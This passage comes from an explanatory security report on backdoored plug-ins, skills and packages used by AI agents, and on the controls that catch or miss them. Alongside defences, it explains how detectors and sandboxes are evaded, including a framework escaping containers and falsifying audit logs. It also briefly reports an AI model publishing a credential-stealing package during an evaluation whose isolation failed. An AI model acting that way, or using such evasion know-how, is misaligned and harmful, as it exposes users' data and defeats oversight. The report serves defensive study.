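The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and leaks may come in clusters. If a plug-in copied every email and the monitor could detect the leak, the share of sessions with an alarm would rise from about 7 to 93 per cent, and the owner would soon notice. False alarms are a bigger problem with backdoors that wait for a rare trigger, because a single real alarm is easy to miss among the false ones.

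Most published tests do not reproduce these conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that attacks made up 38.7 per cent of the test data for one monitor, 45.5 per cent for another and between 16.5 and 59 per cent for a third. A monitor's precision in such a test is weak evidence of what share of its alarms would be real in daily use.

### Leaks that each method would miss

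Different methods miss different attacks, so a clean result from one of them is limited evidence that a plug-in or agent is safe.

| Method | Leaks it would probably miss |
|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Theft worded or coded in a way that matches no rule |
| Language-model review | Theft that seems to fit the plug-in's purpose |
| Combined rules and model | Data sent to a destination that the task normally uses |
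| Attention-based detection | Malicious code in a skill's scripts |
| Running the plug-in in a decoy environment | A backdoor whose trigger does not appear during the test |
| Monitoring the agent's tool calls | Copying inside a plug-in's own code, if it causes no unusual delay |

Attackers can also split the malicious work between plug-ins. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes attacks in which each skill passes inspection on its own and the skills cause harm only when an agent uses them together. A check before installation can't cover later updates, as the altered Paperclip skills showed. Plug-in scanners also can't detect a backdoor in the model's weights.

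The line that postmark-mcp's developer added to copy outgoing emails would have been hard for most of these methods to catch. An email plug-in normally contains code that sets recipients, so pattern rules would have caught the line only if the attacker's address was on a list of known threats. MalSkills follows data to its destination, but here the destination was Postmark's own service. Attention-based detection looks for malicious instructions, and this attack didn't use any.

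A language model reading the code closely might have flagged the stranger's address written into the email tool. Sending a decoy email would have revealed the extra copy if the tester had examined the full request to Postmark, but monitoring the agent's tool calls would have revealed nothing unusual.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests monitors that record the requests programs make to the operating system, including programs that run as MCP servers. These records can reveal a plug-in that opens an unexpected file or contacts an unfamiliar server. The records for the backdoored version of postmark-mcp, however, would have looked the same as those for the clean version.

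## Controls on publishing and installing, checked against real attacks

Controls on publishing and installing check simple facts about a file, such as who published it, whether it has changed since someone approved it, and how long it has been public. Scanners have to recognise malicious behaviour, which is difficult when a plug-in's data theft looks like part of its normal work. The controls can therefore block a backdoor that no scanner would recognise, but they can also let through a malicious file if its publisher, approval and age all look acceptable.

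### Pinning to a hash

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and with modern methods nobody can in practice make a second file that matches. A developer who pins a package stores its hash in a lock file. At every later installation, the installer calculates the hash of the file it has downloaded, H(file), and continues only if

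H(file) = stored hash

A match proves that the file is the one the developer pinned, not that it is safe, so a developer who pins a backdoored release will keep reinstalling the backdoor.

Pinning a version number without a hash is weaker. A release on PyPI can have several files, for different computers or versions of Python, and until July 2026 a project could add files long after publishing the release. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and people who had pinned only the version might have installed it. PyPI warns that the common command pip freeze, which records only names and versions, does not create a secure lock file.

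Since 8 July, PyPI has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Its staff knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, but thought this was only because attackers had not noticed the method.

Staff had discussed the idea in January 2024, but it stalled because some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. They took it up again after the attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx and measured how many projects it would affect. A database query in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* showed that, over about a year, 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days old. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added support for Python 3.14 that late. Projects that want to add files that late now have to publish a new version.

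The rule would not have prevented the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers published new releases. It also leaves each release open to new files for its first 14 days. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because a closed release has no formal definition and software cannot check whether a release is closed. A hash protects better, since it excludes added files no matter when they were added.

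Pinning can't lock the version of code that runs on somebody else's computer. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what the server returns without changing any of the plug-in's files. Pinning the server's address fixes where the agent sends its requests, but not what the server does with them.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Pinning works only if the software confirms that it received the pinned version. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not do this.

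These agents install plug-ins from repositories managed with Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Git identifies each commit, or saved snapshot, by a 40-character hash, and a marketplace can pin a plug-in to the commit it has reviewed. Git also has branches, names that can point to different commits over time. An attacker who controlled a plug-in's repository could name a branch after the pinned hash, point it at malicious code and make it the default branch. When the agent requested the hash, Git used the branch of that name. The agent installed the malicious code and reported that it had successfully installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI used a different sequence of commands but was also vulnerable to a specially named branch.

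*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as one line of code. After fetching the files, the agent should identify which commit it has and stop if it is not the pinned one.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a plug-in already in use without any action by the user. The attacker would need control of the plug-in's repository, but this is realistic. AIR had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, which affected 134,000 agents.

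AIR, which sells its own plug-in marketplace, says millions of agents are vulnerable, but fewer were probably open to attack in practice. AIR acknowledges that a marketplace could block the method that worked on three of the agents if it accepted only hosts that refuse branch names resembling hashes, which in effect means GitHub. Plug-ins hosted on GitHub were therefore probably safe from that method, though not from the one that worked on Gemini CLI.

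AIR reported the flaw to the four companies in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google replied that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. Copilot had no fix when AIR published, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no sign of one in Copilot's list of changes on 27 September. GitHub's documentation still described pinned plug-ins as immune to moved branches.

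Digital Matters also found that OpenAI's release notes mentioned the fix but Anthropic's did not. None of the four companies had published a security advisory by 18 September. Claude Code users who read the release notes to decide whether to update would have seen no reason to hurry.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. If *W* is the length of the wait and *D* is the time between a malicious release's publication and its removal, the wait protects a user when

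W > D

Defenders dealt with the malicious releases of LiteLLM, telnyx, Mastra and agent-framework within hours, so waiting three days before installing new releases would have kept them all out. On the evening of the agent-framework attack, users following this rule would have got version 1.26.0, which was five days old by Read's timeline. The rule would not have stopped the backdoored version of postmark-mcp or the altered Paperclip skills, because both stayed public for more than a week.

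The setting is now widely available. The software developer Simon Willison lists seven package tools, including npm, pip and uv, that had added some form of it by February 2026. PyPI recommends turning it on for the whole computer so that it applies to every installation.

The main objection to a waiting period is that it also delays security fixes. For three days after a fix appears, the user keeps running software with a flaw that attackers may already know about. PyPI therefore advises combining the wait with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates, skip the wait for security updates by default, and a user can turn off the wait for a single installation. These exceptions help only when someone has announced the flaw, because an unannounced fix, like the one in Claude Code, looks the same as any other update.

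A waiting period also works only if someone else finds the malware before the period ends. An early user discovered the LiteLLM attack because the malware crashed a machine. If every user had waited three days, no user's machine would have crashed until the wait ended.

Automated scanners partly answer this, because they examine new packages without waiting. Kurmi (2026) reports that in May a scanner from the security company StepSecurity detected malware in packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. Microsoft's monitoring was similarly quick to detect the Mastra attack. Trent describes a credential-stealing package that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published on PyPI during a security evaluation whose isolation had failed. The package was available for about an hour, and one of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's scanner.

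An attacker can plan for the wait by keeping the malicious code inactive for its first week. Anyone who ran the package in that time would see nothing wrong, though a scanner that reads the code might still notice it. Waiting is therefore poor protection against a quiet backdoor such as the single added line in postmark-mcp. It works much better against mass attacks on popular packages, which defenders have often found within hours. For those attacks, a three-day delay does little harm if known security fixes are exempt.

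### Trusted publishing

Many maintainers publish packages with a token that stays valid until someone revokes it. LiteLLM kept such tokens in its build pipeline, where the compromised scanner could read them.

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository may publish the package and which workflow (a file of build instructions) it must use. When that workflow runs, the code-hosting service gives it a signed identity token. The registry checks this token against the maintainer's settings and, if they match, returns a publishing credential that soon expires, so a thief who copies the credential has to use it almost at once.

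Trusted publishing deals with one common cause of attacks, stolen long-lived credentials. Willison summarises a survey by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda of 18 open-source compromises in 2024 and 2025. About five came from stolen long-lived credentials, five from phishing, four from unsafe pipeline triggers, three from maintainers giving control to an untrustworthy person, and one from an expired web domain. Trusted publishing might also have helped in some of the phishing cases, depending on what the attackers stole.

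An attack on Red Hat's npm packages shows how someone with access to a repository can get around trusted publishing. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how, on 1 June, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 packages. Red Hat's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, so the attackers created temporary branches, some of which existed for only a second, and added a workflow with the same filename as the real one. npm accepted the packages because it checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. PyPI uses the same model.

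A maintainer can close this gap with a GitHub environment, a setting that lets only chosen branches publish. BoostSecurity infers from the successful uploads that Red Hat had not required one. npm now offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. Both protections are optional, so a project can adopt trusted publishing and still have the weakness these attackers used.

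### Signatures and provenance attestations

To sign a file, the publisher combines the file's hash with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. A signature shows who published a file but not what the file does. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed all sixteen versions, and the signature on the malicious one would have been as valid as the others.

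A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a package was built. It links the package's hash to a repository, commit, branch and build system. Projects that use trusted publishing can create attestations automatically through Sigstore, a signing service with a permanent public log.

An installer could refuse any package without an attestation from the expected repository. This would block an attacker who uploads a package by hand with a stolen token, because they can't produce an attestation from the project's pipeline. It would also expose an imitation package that uses a well-known name but comes from a different repository.

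### Malicious packages with valid provenance

An attacker who gets inside the pipeline can obtain a genuine attestation. In the TanStack attack of 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages, all with valid attestations. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build security, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic check ran their code with the project's own permissions. That code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that several workflows shared. When the real release workflow later loaded the cache, the malicious files read the workflow's identity token from memory and published the packages.

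The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. Red Hat's attestations recorded the temporary branches. A user who required the main branch would have rejected those packages, but the usual check is only for an attestation from the right repository.

According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance meets only its Build Level 2, although several reports, including Kurmi's, described the TanStack attestations as meeting Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build system and signed provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot alter another's cache and code inside a build cannot reach the signing secrets. SLSA says a true Level 3 system would have blocked the poisoned cache.

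The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the attack did depend on both the shared cache and the exposed token. Even perfect isolation would not have helped if the attackers had put the backdoor in the source code, because the system would have built and attested it.

A simpler check, an alert for packages published by failed workflow runs, would also have flagged the attack. Both runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test found a problem after the packages had gone out. SLSA estimates that the alert would have detected the attack within minutes.

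### Comparing a package with its source

Most users of open-source software install a finished package without seeing whether it matches the public code. The quickest check is to look for the release's tag in the repository. The malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework releases had none. StepSecurity found the same in the earlier attack on Microsoft's durabletask package, where attackers uploaded three versions within 35 minutes without a matching tag, release or pipeline run. Willison noticed that the poisoned axios releases also lacked a matching GitHub release and suggests treating this as a warning sign. A missing tag is only a hint, since honest maintainers can forget to add one.

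Rebuilding the package from its source is more thorough. Google's OSS Rebuild does this automatically for popular packages. It works out how the maintainers built a package, rebuilds it, removes harmless differences such as compression, and compares the result with the published version. Willison counted 9,513 rebuilt packages in July 2025, including 5,028 on PyPI and 2,048 on npm.

An independent rebuild could have exposed the TanStack attack even though the attestations were valid. SLSA points out that a rebuilder would not have shared the poisoned cache, so its clean copy would have differed from the published package. But rebuilding can't expose a backdoor that is already in the source. In three cases in Valsorda's survey, maintainers handed over control, which is one way an attacker could gain the access needed to add such a backdoor.

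### Inventories

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components, usually with their versions and suppliers. SBOMs for AI systems also list items such as models and training data. These lists do not show whether any component is safe, and they do not block installation.

An inventory is most useful after someone else discovers an attack. FutureSearch's engineer had LiteLLM only because another plug-in depended on it, and many organisations would not have known they had it. With a complete inventory, they could search for the two malicious versions instead of examining every machine. An inventory of skills would also need each skill's hash, because the altered Paperclip skills kept their names.

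KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports a warning from the security company JFrog that removing the package from an affected machine with pip runs the malicious startup file again, because pip starts Python.

### Registry review

A registry could have people or scanners examine each package before publishing it. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, plus new releases of existing ones, and relies on outside researchers to report malware after publication. Reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine, but in the telnyx attack this took several hours.

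Removing a release does not always end an attack. According to KBY Technologies, the attackers uploaded agent-framework 1.26.2 after 1.26.1 had been withdrawn.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes a stricter registry in which people and automated tools would review each component, certify it at one of several levels of assurance, and record where it came from. Agents would then build software only from certified parts. Microsoft already runs a curated collection of this kind for Azure, but Enyedi's broader registry is a design, with no measurements of how many backdoors reviewers would catch. Reviewers would also have to examine every update.

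### The controls against five attacks

Nobody has repeated these attacks with the controls in place, so every verdict in the table is an inference from how the attack worked. The waiting period is three days. The last column assumes an attacker published a model with a backdoor in its weights.

| Control (all verdicts inferred) | LiteLLM | agent-framework | postmark-mcp | Copied Paperclip skills, altered later | Backdoored model |
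|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a hash | Yes, for users pinned to an earlier release | Yes, for users pinned to an earlier release | Yes, until a pinned user chose to update | Yes, if pinned before the change and the agent checked the pin | No, the pin would keep the backdoored file in place |
| Waiting period | Yes, PyPI blocked the releases within three hours | Yes, the releases were gone within an hour | No, it was public for about eight days before the report | No, the altered skills stayed up for about three weeks | Unlikely, because ordinary use would not expose the backdoor |
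| Trusted publishing | Probably, if only the publishing step could obtain a credential | Unknown, because the attackers' way in is unconfirmed | No, the attacker owned the package | No, the attacker owned the repository | No, the attacker owned the account |
| Provenance attestation | Yes, if LiteLLM had issued attestations and installers had required them | Probably, on the same conditions, since the upload seems to have bypassed the pipeline | Only if users had insisted on Postmark's repository | Only if users had insisted on Paperclip's repository | No, a true record of origin would not reveal the backdoor |
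| Comparison with source | Yes, the repository did not contain the malicious code | Yes, the repository did not contain the malicious code | Yes, if compared with Postmark's code | Yes, if compared with the genuine skills | No, weights have no readable source to compare |
| Inventory | No, but it would have helped find affected machines | No, but it would have helped find affected machines | No, but it would have helped find copies still in use | No, and it would have needed hashes to identify altered copies | No, but it would show who used the model if someone exposed it |
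| Registry review | Possibly, because the startup file was suspicious | Possibly, though the code resembled telemetry | Doubtful, because an extra recipient is normal in an email tool | Only if reviewers repeated it after the change and read linked files | Doubtful, because a test without the trigger would find nothing |

The controls work best against the malicious releases of LiteLLM and agent-framework, because outsiders published them under somebody else's name. The attackers behind postmark-mcp and the copied skills published under their own accounts, so they would have passed a check of the publisher's identity. That check would have helped only users who knew that the publisher should have been Postmark or Paperclip.

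The backdoored model gets past every control in the table. If the backdoor is in the prompt template instead, a user can compare the template with the original developer's version, as Fogel and colleagues recommend.

### Changes after the attacks, and current guidance

Dholakia and Jaff announced a new build pipeline for LiteLLM within days of the attack. Unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing would each run in a separate environment. This addresses the cause of the attack, because a compromised scanner would no longer share an environment with the publishing credentials.

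They had also pinned the GitHub components of the pipeline and planned a waiting period for LiteLLM's own dependencies. They were replacing stored tokens with short-lived credentials, and PyPI confirms that both LiteLLM and telnyx have since adopted trusted publishing. They had also begun work on signing releases with Cosign, which is often used for Docker images. Signed images would let users detect a release that someone had replaced or published with stolen credentials, but only if they check the signatures.

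OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, has produced an Agentic Skills Top 10. Trent reports that OWASP treats malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, and also lists weak isolation, untrusted outside instructions and skills with too many privileges. Trent recommends verifying pinned plug-ins cryptographically, turning off automatic updates where that check is incomplete, and installing packages through an internal proxy or approved list.

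PyPI advises developers to use waiting periods and lock files with hashes. It advises maintainers to adopt trusted publishing, pin the components of their build pipelines, require a person to approve each release, and use two-factor authentication on their email and code-hosting accounts as well as their PyPI accounts.

Evidence on how many people follow such advice is patchy. The large share of LiteLLM installations that fetched the latest release suggests that many users neither pinned it nor waited. Willison quotes a late-2024 estimate that roughly 20,000 PyPI packages could produce attestations by default, but this does not show how many users check them. Axios had 101 million downloads a week, yet its maintainers still had an open request to adopt trusted publishing when attackers took over the package.

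## Limits on what a running agent can reach and send

Suppose the online shop has installed a backdoored plug-in, and no scanner or publishing control has caught it. The damage depends on what the plug-in can read, what it can do with the shop's keys and where it can send data.

### A container for each plug-in

A container gives a program only the files, settings and network connections that somebody has granted it. If the shop runs its parcel-tracking plug-in in its own container, a backdoor in that plug-in can't open the email plug-in's key file. Few users get this protection automatically. Li and colleagues note in their analysis of skills that the Model Context Protocol does not require isolation for local servers, and that Claude Code's file and network isolation is optional.

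Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built *AgentBound*, a permission system for MCP servers that resembles Android's. Each plug-in comes with a manifest file that lists the kinds of access it needs. When the plug-in starts, the user narrows these to particular folders, settings and web addresses, and a container blocks all other access.

The first test of the containers used a plug-in that steals an SSH key. Without restrictions, the plug-in sent the key out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the file withheld, it could not read the key. The second test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The containers stopped all nine attacks that tried to exceed the permissions, including a maps plug-in that switched to an attacker's server. They did not stop a clock plug-in whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency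 payments made through a different plug-in, because neither plug-in exceeded its permissions.

The containers added less than half a second to a plug-in's start-up and under a millisecond to each later operation. Deciding what each plug-in needs takes more effort. Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft manifests and sent 96 of them to the plug-ins' developers, most of whom did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is rough, since it matches 17 acceptances and 4 rejections.

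Most plug-ins can't be restricted very tightly. Of 296 popular servers, 83 per cent needed outgoing network access and 74 per cent needed to read files. AgentBound also installs a plug-in's package before it turns on the network limits, so a malicious install script could send out anything already in the container.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that a container around a skill's scripts does not limit the effect of the skill's written instructions. The limits therefore have to apply to the agent's own tools as well.

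### Keys that the plug-in never sees

The shop can limit the damage from a stolen key by restricting it to one job, such as looking up orders, and making it expire soon. Plug-ins can undo some of this protection. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that many MCP servers check authorisation once and then store the credential without tying it to the program that asked for it.

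A credential broker keeps the key away from the plug-in altogether. The plug-in sends the broker a request without a key. The broker checks that the request is going to the right service, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. Code running in the agent's environment made an authenticated request to GitHub but could not find the key in its settings, its files or the request it had prepared. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive showed no key. All 16 checks had the expected result, which is good evidence that the basic mechanism works but little evidence that it would withstand a determined attack.

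One connection failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that someone has to configure the broker correctly for each service.

A backdoored plug-in can still misuse a key through the broker. Kenney and colleagues judged that their broker lowered the risk from keys with too many privileges only from 20 to 15 on a scale from 1 to 25. The broker for healthcare agents described in *Caging the Agents* (2026) therefore also limits the destinations, number and size of requests. Jin, Guo and Cheung go further in *CapSeal* (2026) and grant the agent a narrowly defined action instead of general use of a key. They describe a prototype and a plan for testing it.

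### Lists of permitted destinations

A firewall outside the container can block all connections except those to listed services. This works well against a plug-in that contacts the attacker directly. One of the malicious tools that Hu and colleagues built for MalTool sends each email properly through the provider SendGrid and posts a copy to a separate server. A firewall that allows only SendGrid would block the copy and let the email through.

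Attackers can, however, avoid unfamiliar destinations. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a study of malicious Python packages, describes thefts through Slack, Discord and Telegram, which many companies allow. It also describes thefts through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The malware puts the stolen data into the name it looks up, so the data can leave before there is a connection for the firewall to block. AgentBound looks up the permitted names once at start-up and then blocks all other traffic, which should prevent theft through DNS.

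A destination list still has a weakness, because it identifies a service but not an account or a recipient. If the shop's agent may post to Slack, a list that permits Slack's address also permits messages to an attacker's Slack workspace.

### Labels that follow private data

Information-flow control deals with recipients. It attaches labels to data, carries them along as the agent combines and rewrites the data, and checks them before anything leaves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES in which a label can list the people allowed to read an item. If the agent makes a text *z* from two items *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result:

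readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The agent may send *z* to a set of recipients *R* only if every one of them is an authorised reader:

R ⊆ readers(z)

Only the shop and Anna may read Anna's order, and only the shop and Ben may read Ben's. The agent can email Anna about her order. Only the shop may read a text based on both orders, so the agent can't send it to either customer.

This strictness causes trouble because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that the output must therefore carry the labels of everything the model has read, and these labels accumulate until they are too restrictive to be useful. After reading both orders, the agent could no longer answer either Anna or Ben.

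FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted tool results in variables. The model that plans the work receives only a variable's name, and a second model without tools can read the contents and put a summary in another variable. FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted so it can block important actions that untrusted text may have influenced.

In CaMeL, another system from 2025, the planning model writes a program based on the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

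### Security gained and tasks lost

Researchers have tested these systems mostly against prompt injection, using the AgentDojo benchmark. In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. But the ordinary agent completed 75 per cent of office tasks and 98.8 per cent of banking tasks, while FIDES completed 59 per cent and 52.5 per cent. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks instead of 41 per cent.

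In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several defences on 15 open models, most small enough to run locally. In most of these defences, the agent's own model writes the plan or rules that ordinary code then enforces. In their system, CapLite, fixed code works out the rules from the tools' definitions, and the agent can send messages only to recipients named in the user's request.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per task |
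|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on permitted tool calls | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of how the calls depend on each other | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their contents | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, but no security rules | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

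The two safest systems completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Part of CaMeL's loss came from small models that could not write a working program, and one failed to do so in 68 per cent of runs. Larger models would probably do better, but weak models are not the only cause. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's rules halved its success on banking tasks.

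Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair, because an ordinary agent is safe only if a person approves its important actions. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3 per cent of tasks without any approval, FIDES finished 50.1 per cent, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1 per cent. Prudentia gives the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. Their argument is fair for a company that checks each action, but many users let their agents act without approval.

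An agent can also lose little usefulness when the rules cover only the release of private records. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which runs outside the model's conversation and checks every outgoing message or shared document. People who tried to talk the agent into revealing private information obtained at most 3.3 per cent of it. The agent completed 72.4 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best competing defence.

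Garby and colleagues show that even CaMeL's careful tracking has a gap, because it updates a value's label only when the program changes that value. A program could start with a note that says "in debt" and change it to "not in debt" only for customers who owe nothing. For a customer who does owe money, the program doesn't change the note, so the note stays public and CaMeL allows the agent to send it, even though it reveals the debt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, acknowledges that its version has the same gap.

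### What these systems assume about plug-ins

These results don't apply directly to backdoors. The tests put malicious text in emails, files and webpages, and FIDES, Prudentia, CapLite and FlowSeal all assume that the tools are trustworthy. *PACE* (2026) points out that in real deployments the planning model also reads plug-in descriptions, which an attacker may have written.

Prudentia lets data leave if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. The second condition is an exception that lets a user deliberately share a private file. But Prudentia treats the model and the tool descriptions as trusted, so a backdoor in either could use the same exception to send the file to an outsider. To guard against installed backdoors, the operator would need to apply the recipient rule every time or have a person approve each exception.

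CapLite's rule is stricter about recipients. If a backdoored model proposed an email to an attacker, the code would reject it unless the user's request contained the attacker's address. This is an inference from the design, because Xu and colleagues did not test backdoored models.

### A blind copy through the approved mail provider

The backdoor in postmark-mcp would have passed all these checks, because it added the outsider's address after the model had made its call. FIDES would compare the customer's address in the call with the authorised readers of the order and find a match. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system designed to catch an attacker who keeps an allowed tool and changes the recipient, but here the recipient in the model's call is still correct.

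The altered request then goes to Postmark, a permitted destination, and a broker that holds the mail key adds the key as usual. The outsider gets a copy even though every control has worked as designed.

To stop this, the shop has to check the recipients again after the request has left the plug-in:

recipients in the outgoing request ⊆ recipients approved for this message

A check on outgoing email must compare every recipient, including those copied and blind-copied, with a list of approved recipients from a source the plug-in can't change. If the outgoing request contains a customer and an outsider but only the customer is approved, the check fails and the email is not sent.

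The credential broker is a natural place for the check because it already handles the request, and the plug-in can't bypass it because only the broker has the mail key. The experiments in *ZoneClaw* (2026) show that the list of recipients is available at this point. Their test program checked whether an attack had added a blind copy by reading the list that the mail server received, not the headers a reader sees. It did this after the email had been sent, to score the experiment, but a broker could make the same comparison beforehand.

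The rule has several drawbacks. The broker needs code to parse each mail provider's requests, and it should reject any field it does not recognise, because an attacker might use that field to add recipients. The shop must approve its own archive address in advance. The broker can also read all the mail, so it is another program the shop has to protect.

New recipients are harder to handle. CapLite requires the user to confirm an address that appears only in a tool result. Nobody answered these requests in the test, which caused 8 to 12 per cent of its failed tasks. The shop's agent finds customers' addresses in the order database, so CapLite's rule would require a confirmation for almost every email. A rule that approves replies to whoever wrote in would avoid most of these interruptions. None of these evaluations tested a recipient check on a plug-in's finished requests, so nobody knows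 how many legitimate emails it would block.

Checking an email's recipients does not stop a plug-in from leaking data in the text. An attacker could write to the shop as a customer, and the backdoored plug-in could insert other people's addresses into the text of the reply. The broker could require the text to match the model's draft exactly, but then the plug-in would have almost nothing left to do. It would be simpler for the broker to send the email itself, though the shop would lose any extra features the plug-in provides.

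### Fake credentials as alarms

The shop can also plant fake keys that no honest program would use. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that any attempt to use one is strong evidence of theft, even if nobody noticed the leak. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy system that records which planted key each visitor presents, so its operators can trace a key from theft to first use. If the shop put a different fake key in each plug-in's container, an attempt to use one would show which container had leaked.

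*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief who picks one key at random:

P(detection) = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here *m* is the number of real keys, *k* is the number of fake ones, and β is the chance that the alarm fails. With 3 real keys, 9 fake ones and an alarm that fails one time in ten, the chance is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent. The chance would be higher for malware like that in the LiteLLM releases, which copied every key it found, if the thieves then tried them all.

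The chance drops sharply if the thief can tell which keys are real. PHANTOM notes that software can filter out fakes made from a standard template, because they lack a particular organisation's naming habits. A plug-in may also see which key the agent uses.

Fake keys on the shop's computer would not expose an email plug-in that blind-copies messages to an outsider, because the plug-in doesn't need to search for keys. The shop could instead send itself an email containing a fake login. If somebody later tried the login, the shop would know an outsider had read the message. But it would find out only after the theft, and only if the thief used the login.

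### Records that link a plug-in to its actions

After an alarm, the shop needs to find out which plug-in was responsible and what else it took. An inventory lists the installed plug-ins and an ordinary log lists the actions, but neither connects the two. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a graph called Agent-BOM, which links each model, plug-in and stored memory to the goals, decisions and actions in which the agent used it. An investigator can trace a suspicious action back to its source, then forward to everything else that source affected.

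The graph was built from live runs of OpenClaw and used to reconstruct four staged attacks, including one through a malicious plug-in. These demonstrations do not show how often the method would find the cause of an unfamiliar attack.

The graph could reveal a blind copy only if it recorded both the model's call and what the plug-in sent. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test environment that captures the requests MCP servers send to outside services. Giving each plug-in its own credential would also help, because the mail provider's logs would show which plug-in sent the message. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes records that link every action to a credential and to the person who authorised it.

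### When the framework is the backdoored part

These limits are much weaker if the backdoor is in the framework that enforces them. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenClaw's own gateway controls access. The tool that collects data for Agent-BOM also runs inside OpenClaw, as a plug-in. An attacker who controlled the framework could skip the access checks and then write a record that shows nothing wrong.

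The table shows how a backdoored framework could defeat each limit and where the shop could enforce it instead. These are inferences from how the limits work, since the studies did not test a backdoored framework.

| Limit | What a backdoored framework could do | Where to enforce it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in containers | Start a plug-in without one, or steal the data itself | In the operating system, with the framework in a container too |
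| Credentials | Copy the keys | In a broker that runs under a separate account or on another machine |
| Permitted destinations | Ignore the list | In a firewall that the framework can't change |
| Information-flow labels | Remove or change them | At the database and the broker, outside the framework |
| Recipient check | Add the attacker to the approved recipients | In the broker, using the shop's own records |
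| Audit records | Leave out or falsify entries | In logs kept by the broker, the firewall and the mail provider |

Moving a control to another program helps only if the framework can't command that program. *MCP-38* warns that software with access to the control socket of Docker, a widely used container system, can start a new container with full access to the computer. A framework that manages its own containers through that socket could escape from them. The shop also still has to trust the software that enforces the limits. AgentBound, for example, relies on Docker and the Linux kernel, and a flaw in either could let a plug-in escape.

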